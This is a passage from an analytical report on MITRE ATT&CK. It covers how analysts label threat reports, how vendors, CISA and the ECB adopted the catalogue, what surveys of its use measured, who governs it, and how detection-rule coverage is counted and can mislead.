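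- A sentence gives the effect but not the method. If the malware "was still there after a restart", one annotator infers a technique and the other doesn't.
- A sentence gives only the attacker's goal, such as taking data out of the network. One annotator picks the likeliest technique and the other leaves the sentence without a label.

A written rule can settle cases like these, but another team may write a different rule.

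Agreement also varied widely between techniques. Ryan and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each of the 114 techniques in their data, and 49 of them (43%) fell below their target of 0.7, after annotators had gone back over 981 sentences where agreement was poor. The 43% is a rough figure, though. The cross-checks covered samples of only 195 and 98 sentences, and 27 of the techniques occurred just once in the dataset, so a single sentence could decide a rare technique's score.

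Della Penna and colleagues' main agreement score covers only the passages that both annotators marked, so it is a poor measure of how often one annotator sees a technique where the other sees nothing. They also give counts for one report on a phishing campaign, in which one annotator marked 22 passages and the other marked 19. Depending on how closely the marked text had to match, the annotators had 9 to 12 passages in common and gave 6 to 9 of those the same technique. By the most generous count, they marked 29 different passages between them and fully agreed on 9.

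None of the four studies tested the people who curate ATT&CK. Cheng and colleagues came closest when they reviewed TRAM, a set of labelled reports from MITRE's CTID. In the 21 reports they re-examined, they found labels on sentences that only gave background, and unlabelled sentences that clearly described techniques. CTID made the set to train software rather than to serve as a reference, so their findings may not be a fair guide to ATT&CK itself.

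A few labelling mistakes have little effect on the data for common techniques. PowerShell, for example, would stay near the top of the list even if MITRE had misread several reports. Mistakes matter more for rare techniques. Saha and colleagues' audit found 147 techniques with only one group linked to them, and in such cases a different reading of one sentence could remove the link.

Software may eventually take over more of this reading, which would let MITRE use more of the reports that Malpedia lists. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their sentences, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.22 out of 1. F1 combines the share of techniques a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Cheng and colleagues did far better by splitting the job into steps. Their system proposes several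 techniques for each action, then checks each one against the sentence and MITRE's definition. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it scored 0.87 on their own reports, compared with 0.58 when the same model reasoned through a whole report at once.

### What never reaches the catalogue

Even with perfect labelling, ATT&CK would cover only the attacks that somebody chose to write about. Much of this reporting comes from security companies, which mostly see their own customers' networks. Volexity, for example, discovered the Nearest Neighbor intrusion because the victim was a client. Sometimes the company that published the evidence also helps with the entry. MITRE ATT&CK (2026) credits an ESET researcher, Dominik Breitenbacher, on its page for MirrorFace, the group in ESET's report on the diplomatic institute. Few people would know the case better, but the entry then relies on the same company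 for both evidence and advice.

The Nearest Neighbor entry rests on a single report, and more sources would help. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automatic labelling methods on 90 reports about three well-known attacks, including the SolarWinds breach. Combining reports on the same attack raised F1 scores by about 26%, and most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. People may need fewer reports than software does, but both benefit because one report may explain the attackers' aims while another may analyse their malware.

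ATT&CK v15.1 listed 92 techniques for Lazarus, the North Korean group, while a quarter of all groups had seven or fewer. Lazarus may be more versatile, but researchers have also been writing about it for years. A defender who ranks groups by their number of listed techniques is therefore partly ranking them by how much has been written about them.

Security firms also have more reason to publish a report on a novel intrusion than on another case of ordinary phishing. Volexity presented the Wi-Fi intrusion as a "novel attack vector". This preference probably affects which intrusions enter the catalogue more than which steps do, because a report on a novel intrusion also covers its routine steps. Most of the 18 techniques in the Nearest Neighbor entry are routine, such as PowerShell and remote desktop.

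The lean towards Windows is harder to judge. Three of the ten techniques linked to the most groups in Saha and colleagues' audit involve Windows tools or settings, and none of the ten is specific to Linux or macOS. The catalogue's Windows origins may be part of the reason, but most office computers run Windows, so attackers do spend much of their time on Windows machines.

MITRE describes its campaign entries as a subset of what open reports contain, and it has tried to fill some of the gaps. It listed better coverage of criminal groups among the main changes in its October 2024 release, and the October 2026 release added entries on attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of the Mexican government.

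Other collections of reports suggest that the most common techniques are much the same across sources. Della Penna and colleagues worked with a large logistics company that ran its paid intelligence reports through a language model for three months. The most frequent techniques were phishing, command interpreters such as PowerShell, and disguised files, which were also common in the researchers' own dataset. The rankings differ somewhat below the top few techniques. Encrypting a victim's data for ransom ranks fourth in Ryan and colleagues' incident reports, but it isn't among the ten techniques that ATT&CK v15.1 linked to the most groups.

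All of these collections still consist of written reports. In *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Rahman and Williams (2022) searched an earlier version of the catalogue for techniques that attackers tend to use together, and called their results an approximation because the data came from such reports. They urged organisations to look for techniques on their own networks and publish what they find, which would also capture attacks that nobody thought worth reporting.

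## How threat reports and government advisories adopted ATT&CK

MITRE's curators have less work when a report already contains ATT&CK labels, as CERT Polska's report on the attack in Poland did. In 2015 hardly anyone outside MITRE would have written a report that way. Over the next ten years security companies, the US government and European bank supervisors adopted the vocabulary, although MITRE could not require them to.

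### Why each new user helps the others

Suppose 20 security firms each describe attacks in their own terms, and each wants to compare its findings with all the others. Every pair of firms needs a table that translates one set of terms into the other. Each firm has 19 partners, and dividing by two avoids counting a pair twice:

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 tables

If every firm maps its terms to one shared list instead, 20 tables are enough. A twenty-first firm would need only one new table rather than 20. The other 20 firms would also benefit, because they could read its reports without extra work. Economists call this a network effect. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) made the same point when it argued that information sharing would improve as more organisations used ATT&CK in their analysis.

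How much work a shared list saves depends on how many firms take part. Three firms form three pairs, so translating between each pair takes no more work than mapping each firm's terms to a shared list. This may be one reason so few people responded to ATT&CK in 2015, though they also had reason to ignore a matrix that covered only Windows.

In practice, the saving is smaller than a drop from 190 tables to 20. Many firms never need to compare findings with each other, and a hospital that buys reports from two suppliers needs only one table to compare them. Translating through ATT&CK also loses detail, because the labels leave out procedures and trained analysts often disagree about which label fits.

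A network effect doesn't guarantee a common vocabulary either. Security firms still use their own names for attacker groups, even though readers would benefit from a single name for each. The intruders in the Wi-Fi case have at least four. Techniques were probably easier to agree on because two firms can see the same PowerShell command in their records, whereas a group name depends on each firm's judgement about which intrusions belong together.

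Once a company has used ATT&CK for a few years, its detection rules, archived reports and training notes all contain ATT&CK numbers. If it found a better catalogue and had 400 rules to relabel at ten minutes each, one analyst could finish in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. But the company's suppliers would still send alerts with ATT&CK numbers, and new staff would arrive knowing only ATT&CK, so it would have to keep translating for as long as everyone else used the old catalogue. The work of switching protects ATT&CK even from a somewhat better rival. MITRE's own renumbering in 2020 gives an idea of how much work that is, since users got about three months to prepare for a new version of the same catalogue.

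Other models remain in use despite the effort of switching away from ATT&CK. The SANS Institute (2023), a US security training organisation, reported in a presentation that 85.6% of respondents used ATT&CK to track their coverage and 42.4% used Lockheed Martin's kill chain. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 28% used both. A team can easily combine them by sorting ATT&CK techniques under the kill chain's stages.

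### What each side gained

Security vendors had reason to want a vocabulary that no competitor owned. A firm that labelled its alerts with a rival's terms would be advertising the rival, whereas MITRE sells no competing product. In July 2020 McAfee announced that its cloud security product was the first of its kind to map threats to ATT&CK. The announcement shows that McAfee thought ATT&CK would help sales, but not that ATT&CK's neutrality was what attracted it. Vendors may also have benefited more directly. One member company quoted in the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* said that working on the center's projects had helped it develop a product against insider threats faster than it could have alone.

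ATT&CK let buyers compare products by asking every vendor about the same techniques. In TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK: How it has evolved and grown* (2020), Adam Pennington credits customers with pushing vendors to support ATT&CK in more of their products. But comparing products may not have been most buyers' main reason for using ATT&CK. In Oltsik and Gruber's *SOC Modernization and the Role of XDR* (2022), 29% of the 335 organisations asked how they used ATT&CK said it guided their selection or testing of products.

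There is better evidence that ATT&CK helps analysts merge labelled reports on a group into one profile. In 2021, CISA said it used ATT&CK for this and for tracking trends. In the *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) of people who work in cyber threat intelligence (CTI), 65% of respondents used ATT&CK to profile attackers.

A widely used catalogue presumably helps MITRE show its government sponsors that their money is well spent. This is conjecture, but MITRE does present adoption as evidence of value. When MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for ATT&CK, it cited a survey of North American organisations to support its claim that "ATT&CK's value is reflected in its adoption and trust".

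People who sell, use or maintain ATT&CK explain its spread differently. Strom and colleagues credit its grounding in real attacks. In 2020, according to TechTarget, Brian Kime of the research firm Forrester thought it was popular because it helped companies decide what data to collect and what detections to build. That same year, McAfee's Sekhar Sarukkai pointed to cloud services and working from home, which had left companies with less control over their own systems. Sarukkai's explanation fits ATT&CK's later growth better than its early growth because, by Kime's dating, ATT&CK had overtaken other intrusion frameworks more than two years before the pandemic.

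### From security firms to CISA

Kime dated that change to late 2017 or early 2018. By 2018 MITRE was also releasing the catalogue in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for exchanging threat information between programs. In a STIX file, each technique, group and piece of software has its own record. Other records link these entries, for example to show that a group uses a technique, and include the source. A vendor can load the file into its product instead of copying hundreds of entries from a website by hand. The product can then display a technique's name beside an alert, and the vendor can load a new file when MITRE changes the catalogue.

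Vendors also began to put tables of techniques in their reports. Defenders can check the listed techniques against their existing rules before reading the full report. It is hard to say how common these tables became. Only 13% of the reports that Saha and colleagues searched contained technique identifiers. The share is probably higher among new reports, since some of those searched are older than ATT&CK, but MITRE clearly still had to label most of its sources itself.

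By October 2020, CISA commonly used ATT&CK in its alerts, according to TechTarget. A joint alert with the FBI about a Russian state-sponsored group breaking into US government networks referred readers to ATT&CK for all the tactics and techniques it mentioned. Such alerts reach many organisations that have never bought a threat intelligence report, and give them a practical reason to learn ATT&CK's technique numbers.

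On 2 June 2021 CISA published *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK® Mapping*, a 20-page guide with instructions and worked examples for mapping adversary behaviour to ATT&CK. SecurityWeek reported that CISA had cited studies in which many security professionals weren't using ATT&CK to its full potential. The guide covers mapping from a finished report and from raw attack data. It also warns that ATT&CK doesn't include every adversary behaviour, which matters when an analyst is tempted to force an unfamiliar action into the nearest technique.

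CISA (2023) updated the guide on 17 January 2023, and on 1 March it released Decider, a free tool that guides analysts to a technique through a series of questions. Such a tool can make labelling quicker and may make it more consistent, but it can't fill in details missing from the report.

CISA's support is weaker evidence of independent uptake than it looks. CISA produced both the guide and Decider with the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, a research centre that MITRE runs and CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, owns. The institute worked with the ATT&CK team on both, so MITRE was helping one of its sponsors promote a MITRE product. CISA still had to find ATT&CK useful enough to put in its alerts, but MITRE's existing relationship with the department gave ATT&CK an advantage over outside catalogues.

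CISA's guide also can't have started the trend, since it appeared about three years after the change that Kime described. In *MITRE ATT&CK at Seven*, the vendor AttackIQ's account of a 2022 conference talk, MITRE's Cat Self attributes the early growth to practitioners, because "MITRE is not an organization that can mandate things".

### Test attacks on European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. A red team attacks a bank's live systems using the methods of real attackers who could plausibly target it. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs these tests for the banks it supervises under a framework called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), and published a guide to the process in November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation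 guide under DORA* (2025).

ATT&CK is used at the planning stage. A threat intelligence company first studies the bank and decides which attackers are most likely to target it. It then writes at least three attack scenarios. One must threaten the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one its confidentiality. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (January 2025) tells the company to use the latest version of ATT&CK as the model for these scenarios. The company matches each attacker and objective to the tactics, techniques and procedures the attacker would most likely use, and the red team bases its attack on the result.

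The ECB illustrates this with a state-backed group that wants to steal sensitive data. The tactic is Exfiltration, the technique is Automated Exfiltration, and the procedures describe how two pieces of malware, Machete and USBStealer, send out the files they collect. The example shows the format well, but a provider could easily fill in the procedures by copying whatever ATT&CK lists under the technique. A useful scenario needs evidence that the chosen attacker uses those procedures.

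Afterwards the red team writes a report. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks, in its advice on drafting, for a summary of the attack scenarios "in line with the MITRE ATT&CK framework". The report must also include the tactics, techniques and procedures that the team used, whether or not they worked, but the list of required contents doesn't mention ATT&CK. The ECB is stricter about another American framework, saying that the red team "must" sort its findings by the functions that the US standards agency NIST uses, such as Detect and Respond.

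A bank could therefore probably meet the requirements with a different vocabulary, but a provider that follows the ECB's guidance will use ATT&CK. The guidance is good evidence that an institution with no obvious tie to MITRE has adopted ATT&CK. It is also some evidence of influence on testing, because ATT&CK helps determine what the red team tries. It is less clear how much ATT&CK changes the attacks, because the tests are meant to copy real attackers with or without a catalogue, and the ECB wants red teams to switch techniques if the planned ones don't work.

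### What the surveys measured

Surveys since 2020 have repeatedly found that more than 80% of security teams use ATT&CK, but the surveys polled different groups, and "use" can mean very different things.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee and UC Berkeley, published October 2020 | Security leaders at 325 companies with at least 1,000 employees, in the UK, the US and Australia | Use of ATT&CK | More than 80% |
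| Oltsik and Gruber, April 2022 | 376 IT and security professionals in the US and Canada, 84% of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Use of ATT&CK for security operations | 48% extensively, 41% to a limited extent |
| Oltsik and Gruber, same survey | The same 376 people | Tools and standards in their threat detection programme, chosen from a list | 41% chose ATT&CK |
| Brown and Sfakianakis, published May 2025 | 489 threat intelligence professionals, 191 of them at security service providers | Use of ATT&CK for any of the purposes in a list | 86% |

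Oltsik and Gruber's two results show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. When they asked directly whether an organisation used ATT&CK for security operations, 89% said yes. When they asked what the organisation used in its threat detection programme, and listed ATT&CK alongside rule formats such as Sigma, only 41% selected it. Some respondents may not have considered a catalogue part of a detection programme, and others may have used ATT&CK so lightly that they didn't think of it.

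MITRE later repeated the 89% as the share of organisations using ATT&CK, without mentioning that nearly half of them used it only to a limited extent. MITRE also appears to have cited this survey in 2026, when it reported that more than 80% of North American organisations considered ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. In Oltsik and Gruber's survey the two answers add up to 81%, but the question asked about future importance and included related MITRE projects such as D3FEND, a catalogue of defences. The figure may therefore overstate how important ATT&CK was to respondents at the time. Security vendors sponsored the research, and many of them sell products that use ATT&CK.

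The 2020 survey has similar ties. McAfee released it three months after advertising its own ATT&CK support, and TechTarget describes MITRE as a partner in the study. Even so, some of the results were unflattering. About 45% of respondents said their greatest difficulty was that ATT&CK didn't work well with their security products, and 43% found it hard to map events to techniques. Fewer than half (49%) were highly confident that their products would detect the techniques in the cloud matrix. Only 19% had reached the maturity that Sarukkai thought a company needed before it could use ATT&CK to automate its responses to attacks, roughly one company for every four that used ATT&CK.

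Brown and Sfakianakis surveyed a more specialised group in 2025. Of their respondents, 84% used ATT&CK for threat hunting (searching a network for intruders that no alert has revealed) and 76% used it for detection engineering. In Oltsik and Gruber's broader 2022 sample, only 24% of the organisations that used ATT&CK used it to guide how they wrote detection rules. Practice may have changed between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from asking specialists. Nearly two-fifths of the 2025 respondents worked for security service providers, whose customers expect them to know ATT&CK.

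The same problem makes it hard to follow ATT&CK's use over time. CXO Insight ME, a trade publication, reported that over 95% of respondents to the 2024 SANS survey used ATT&CK, compared with 86% a year later. One team in ten probably didn't give it up in a year, because switching is difficult, so a change in the sample or the question is a better explanation. The next survey shows continuing demand for the kind of information ATT&CK contains. The SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that 77% of security executives made specific attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures a priority for the coming year. However, only 67 executives responded, and they may want this information without using ATT&CK to organise it.

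Together, the surveys are good evidence that most security teams at large companies in a few rich countries know ATT&CK and use it for something. They are much weaker evidence about small companies, or about how much of a team's daily work depends on ATT&CK.

### Who looks after the catalogue

MITRE's licence for ATT&CK allows free commercial use if copies include the copyright notice and the licence. A vendor can therefore build the whole catalogue into a product without negotiating a contract, and a small company can use the same entries as a large bank.

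Keeping the catalogue up to date costs money, however. MITRE had 133 people working on ATT&CK in 2025, out of about 1,000 in its cybersecurity practice, according to its technology chief, Charles Clancy, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Between 12 and 15 of the 133 ran the product tests. Clancy didn't say how many of the others read reports and write entries.

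MITRE depends heavily on US government money, which can be risky. In April 2025 it nearly lost funding for another of its catalogues, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives software flaws standard numbers, much as ATT&CK does for techniques. MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire on 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract by 11 months just in time, as Virginia Business (2025) reported. That same month MITRE began laying off more than 400 employees in Virginia in anticipation of government funding cuts, according to SecurityWeek.

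ATT&CK came through this period without a visible interruption. The security company Delinea, in *How CISA funding cuts will impact your dependence on MITRE ATT&CK*, found no public reports of cuts to ATT&CK's funding and pointed to the release of version 18 on 28 October 2025. MITRE has kept releasing new versions since then, most recently version 20 in October 2026. But the CVE episode shows that wide use doesn't protect a catalogue from a lapsed contract. If MITRE ever stopped maintaining ATT&CK, its licence would let others keep copies online, but they would still have to replace the staff who read the reports and agree on who could assign new numbers.

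Member companies fund CTID's research, which had produced 52 projects in six years by its 2025 report. These include tools and mappings that build on ATT&CK, and CTID publishes them for anyone to use. The members propose ideas and choose which projects to join, so the research is likely to follow the needs of large banks and security vendors more closely than those of organisations that can't afford to take part.

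On 25 February 2026 MITRE announced the ATT&CK Advisory Council, which will advise on ATT&CK's strategy, content, quality standards and long-term future. MITRE calls the council independent, though Clancy and Pennington hold two of its twelve seats. Six members come from companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Recorded Future, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. The other four come from JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, CISA and Purdue University. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and HCA Healthcare also help to fund CTID.

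The council gives some of ATT&CK's heaviest users a formal way to object if a change would break their products or rules. But its members have no governing authority, according to MITRE's *ATT&CK Advisory Council* page, so MITRE still decides what goes into the matrix and when the numbers change.

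## Detection rules and the meaning of coverage

Detection engineers tag their rules with ATT&CK IDs, so they do much of the updating when MITRE changes those IDs. Managers and buyers use the tags to measure coverage.

### From a technique to a coloured square

Suppose an engineer wants to detect Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), in which an attacker disguises a file to get it past security software. An attacker can do this with certutil, a Windows program for managing security certificates. Certutil can also convert any file to base64, which represents the contents as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. This could make stolen documents look like harmless text as they leave the network.

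Next, the engineer needs a record that would show this happening. MITRE's April 2026 release listed 106 kinds of record for the Enterprise matrix. One is process creation, which records a program starting. Windows logs it as event 4688, and the free logging tool Sysmon logs it as event 1. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* puts both among the most useful events for detecting techniques.

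The public Sigma collection already has a rule for this use of certutil, which Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, use as an example:

| Part of the rule | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Log source | Process creation on Windows | Selects the records to check |
| Program | The file name is certutil.exe, or the original name is CertUtil.exe | Finds certutil, even if someone has renamed it |
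| Command | Contains "-encode" | Ignores certutil's other functions |
| Tags | attack.defense-evasion and attack.t1027 | Maps the rule to a tactic and a technique |
| False positives | Legitimate use of the encode function | Warns analysts what else may set off the rule |
| Level | Medium | Suggests how urgently to respond |

The rule raises an alert when both the program and the command match. An attacker can rename the file, which defeated a rule in the second Fort Meade game, but the original name that Microsoft builds into the program stays the same. Sysmon records that original name but event 4688 doesn't, so a company that collects only event 4688 would still miss a renamed copy.

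The engineer converts the rule into the query language of the company's software, tests it, and adjusts it if it raises too many false alarms. The engineer then colours the T1027 square green on a heat map, perhaps in ATT&CK Navigator, MITRE's free tool for marking up the matrix.

Engineers also write a rule after reading about an attack, then look up the ATT&CK technique number. A technique tag on a rule is therefore good evidence that they use ATT&CK's vocabulary, but weak evidence that ATT&CK led them to write the rule.

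### One procedure in ten

The certutil rule would miss an attacker who converted the file with PowerShell or hid the data inside a picture, though both count as T1027. Suppose a team knows of ten procedures for a technique and its only rule catches one of them:

technique coverage = 1 technique with a rule / 1 technique = 100%

procedure coverage = 1 procedure caught / 10 known procedures = 10%

A second team that detects all ten procedures would get the same green square. If the first team detected only one of ten known procedures for each of 50 techniques, its heat map would show 50 green squares, but its rules would miss 450 of the 500 procedures.

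The 10% figure can also mislead, because a rule that catches only one procedure still catches most attacks of this kind if nine in ten attackers use that procedure. The team also can't know how many procedures it has never heard of, because ATT&CK lists only those that have turned up in its sources.

### Four sets of rules in 2022

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared the detection rules in three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) with the Sigma collection. They copied the rules in October 2022, so their figures don't show what these products detect now. They measured coverage against the 191 Enterprise techniques in ATT&CK v11 and ignored sub-techniques, which the products rarely used in their tags.

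| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with technique tags | 867 | 911 | 473 | 2,195 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) | 151 (79%) |
| Coverage from rules rated high or above | 46% (by severity) | 25% (by risk) | 26% (by risk) | 62% (by urgency) |

Splunk had nearly twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques. Many rules covered the same few techniques. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers use trusted Windows programs to run their own code. On a heat map, that technique gets one green square, the same as a technique with one rule.

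The last row of the table matters because some rules are very weak. One Splunk rule raises an alert whenever somebody runs curl or wget, two common tools for downloading files. Splunk gave it a risk score of 1 out of 100, but it still counts as coverage of Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), the technique that brought the remote-control program onto the accountant's PC. Ignoring all such rules is probably too harsh, since a weak alert can be useful when a stronger rule has fired on the same computer. The percentages in that row also depend on each maker's own ratings, so they are weak evidence of which product was better.

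The three commercial products together covered 138 of the 191 techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the other 53 and agreed on likely reasons no product had a rule for them. Some techniques had more than one reason, so the numbers add up to more than 53.

| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The available detection methods don't work well | 21 | Malware that runs only on its intended target (T1480) |
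| The activity is on systems other than the computers that the product watches | 13 | Compromise Infrastructure (T1584) |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token (T1528) |
| MITRE's detection advice is too vague | 9 | Data from Configuration Repository (T1602) |
| The activity is on somebody else's website or service | 8 | Studying the victim on social media (T1591) |
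| Detection requires following a chain of events | 4 | Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure (T1578) |
| The activity involves hardware or firmware | 3 | Hardware Additions (T1200) |
| The activity involves removable media, such as USB drives | 3 | Data from Removable Media (T1025) |
| The activity depends on human behaviour | 1 | Phishing for Information (T1598) |
| Unknown | 2 | Browser Information Discovery (T1217) |

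A target's own security software can't detect some of these techniques, however good its rules are. In the Nearest Neighbor intrusion, for example, the attackers broke into neighbouring organisations, which MITRE files under T1584, and the target's software couldn't have recorded those break-ins.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that many ATT&CK techniques are difficult or impossible to turn into effective rules. For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE itself warned that its suggested methods don't work well. The case for "impossible" is weaker, because Sigma covered 151 techniques, 13 more than the three products combined, and so must have had rules for at least 13 of the 53 that the products missed. Some of those rules may be poor, but volunteers were able to write them. A vendor could probably have raised its percentage the same way, but its customers would have had more false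 alarms.

### The same command under different numbers

The researchers also found 37 threats, including malware, software flaws and attacker groups, that were named in the rules of at least two of the commercial products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique, and the products agreed completely on only one. Across all the threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%.

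Those figures exaggerate the disagreement over labels, because an attacker group does many things and two products may have rules for different parts of its attacks. For example, the three products linked the criminal group FIN7 to 14 techniques, with no overlap, but some of their rules may have covered different behaviour.

Rules that detect the same behaviour are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for nslookup, a tool that looks up internet names, because attackers can hide messages in lookups. Elastic tagged its rule Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under Command and Control, while Splunk chose Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. Both labels are reasonable, since a lookup can carry instructions in or data out. But the same command would lead an analyst using Elastic to think the attacker was controlling the computer, and one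 using Splunk to think the attacker was stealing data.

Virkud and colleagues describe several pairs like this, including two Carbon Black rules with different labels for overlapping behaviour. They don't measure how often this happens, but the examples cast doubt on the combined figure of 138 techniques. A company that bought a second product might see more green squares partly because the second vendor had labelled the same behaviour differently.

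When the researchers shared their results with MITRE, one staff member suggested that varied labels might be a good thing. That is plausible when an experienced analyst uses the label to understand an alert, but varied labels are a problem for a buyer comparing two products' coverage percentages, because the products may have counted the same detection under different techniques.

MITRE's guidance warns users not to treat the ATT&CK matrix as a bingo card. Still, Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors using ATT&CK in their advertising. Staff at a cyber risk assessment company told the researchers that customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure". Marketing staff at one vendor in the study welcomed the findings as a counterweight to the emphasis on coverage in product reports.

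MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules that each of four public collections has for each technique, so readers can at least distinguish a technique with one rule from a technique with fifty. The Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* says that service providers should report their detection coverage every month.

### When a rule narrows and its tag stays the same

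By April 2026 the main Sigma collection had grown to 3,110 rules. Dhananjeyan and U studied the rules whose detection logic had changed at least once since 2016. Of these, 2,127 had technique tags, covering 329 techniques and sub-techniques with a median of three rules each. About a quarter of the 329 (84) had only one rule, though some may also have had rules that the study left out because their logic had never changed.

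Sigma doesn't check tags automatically, and some are wrong. One rule that detects failed attempts to open the database of Windows services is tagged Application Window Discovery, which is a different behaviour. Other tags are correct but imprecise. About a third of the collection's rules are tagged only with parent techniques, even where ATT&CK offers sub-techniques.

A correct tag can also become misleading as its rule changes. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. The rule then detects less, but its tag and its green square stay the same. Dhananjeyan and U found 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that about 87% of exclusions are still in force three years later.

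One rule in the collection detects programs that load a Windows library used to manage shadow copies, the backups that Windows keeps of files. Backup software loads this library, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. In October 2022 the maintainers excluded every program in the Program Files folders from the rule. They added a comment asking users to replace this exclusion with exclusions for the specific programs they run, but the public rule still had it in April 2026. An attacker with the administrator rights needed to put a program in those folders can therefore avoid detection by this rule.

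Many other exclusions are easier to exploit. Of those based on file paths, 64% would apply to a program without special rights if the attacker gave it the right name. Dhananjeyan and U didn't look for attackers doing this, but they cite an experiment in which researchers found ways around nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network. Dhananjeyan and U's counts are approximate because they found the exclusions automatically. When one author checked a sample by hand, 48 of the 58 cases that could be decided were real exclusions.

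### Retagging for v19

MITRE released ATT&CK v19 on 28 April 2026 and split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The change affected many rules because Defense Evasion had been the largest column in the matrix Virkud and colleagues used, with 42 techniques. The next day, Sigma's maintainers retagged their whole collection in a single update. The certutil rule needed a new tactic tag even though neither its logic nor the attack had changed.

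Companies that use Sigma's public rules could download the updated versions, but they had to update their own rules themselves. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can find the affected rules. Elastic's software no longer lets them choose ATT&CK labels from v18 or earlier.

The identifier TA0005 used to mean Defense Evasion and now means Stealth, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. If a company's records store only the identifier, an old rule for detecting attackers who switch off security software will appear under Stealth, although that behaviour now belongs under Defense Impairment.

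Coverage percentages can also fall when ATT&CK adds techniques. A product that covered 100 of the 191 techniques in v11 had 52% coverage. If all 100 were still in the matrix in v20, which has 227 techniques, the same product would have 44%. A manager who compared the two figures might think that detection had got worse.

The split may still be worthwhile, since hiding from security software and disabling it require different responses. But such corrections take more work as more people build on a catalogue, so MITRE has reason to settle awkward cases in ATLAS soon, such as whether prompt injection belongs under Execution.

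### MITRE's changes to detection advice

MITRE rewrote ATT&CK's detection advice in v18, released in October 2025. *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (Kovacs, 2025) describes two new kinds of entry. A detection strategy gives the general approach to detecting a technique, and an analytic gives the logic for a particular platform, such as Windows or Linux. In Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*, Adam Pennington called this the most significant change to ATT&CK's defensive side since 2020.

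The new entries are meant to help engineers look for a chain of behaviour instead of a single event. This could help with the four techniques in the 2022 comparison that needed such a chain, and with another nine that vendors may have avoided because the advice was vague. By v19 the Enterprise matrix had 697 detection strategies, equal to its total number of techniques and sub-techniques, and 1,758 analytics, about 2.5 per strategy. But better advice doesn't change how people count coverage, and a vendor can still mark a technique as covered when it has only one rule for it.

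### Measuring the rule as well as the tag

CTID has been working on the counting problem. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes measuring coverage by "implementations", the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. An implementation is broader than a procedure because it leaves out details such as the name of the attacker's file. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task with schtasks.exe, with PowerShell, or by editing the Windows registry directly. These leave different traces, so a rule for one may miss the others. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its coverage of that technique is 2/8.

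The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also scores each detection on robustness, which is how hard it is to evade, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity. Its *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0* has five levels of robustness. The lowest level covers values that an attacker can change at will, such as a file name, and the highest covers behaviour that the technique can't do without. The certutil rule would probably fall in the middle, because the "-encode" option belongs to a program already on the computer. The attacker can't rename the option but can use another program.

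An engineer often has to trade one quality for the other, as the Fort Meade team did when it accepted more false alarms to catch renamed tools. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) calls a technique ambiguous when the recorded data can't show whether the person behind it meant harm. Its *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* recommends checking what else happened around the same time, much as MITRE advised for scheduled tasks in 2017.

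CTID's Detection Coverage Calculator works out all three measures automatically from Sigma rules. CTID built its list of implementations by running ATT&CK's procedure examples and Atomic Red Team's tests through a language model. The accuracy of the fraction 2/8 therefore depends on that list, and if someone discovers a ninth implementation, the team's coverage falls to 2/9. The calculator's detailed data on log fields also covers only Sysmon and Windows Security events, so it is of little help with cloud services or Macs.

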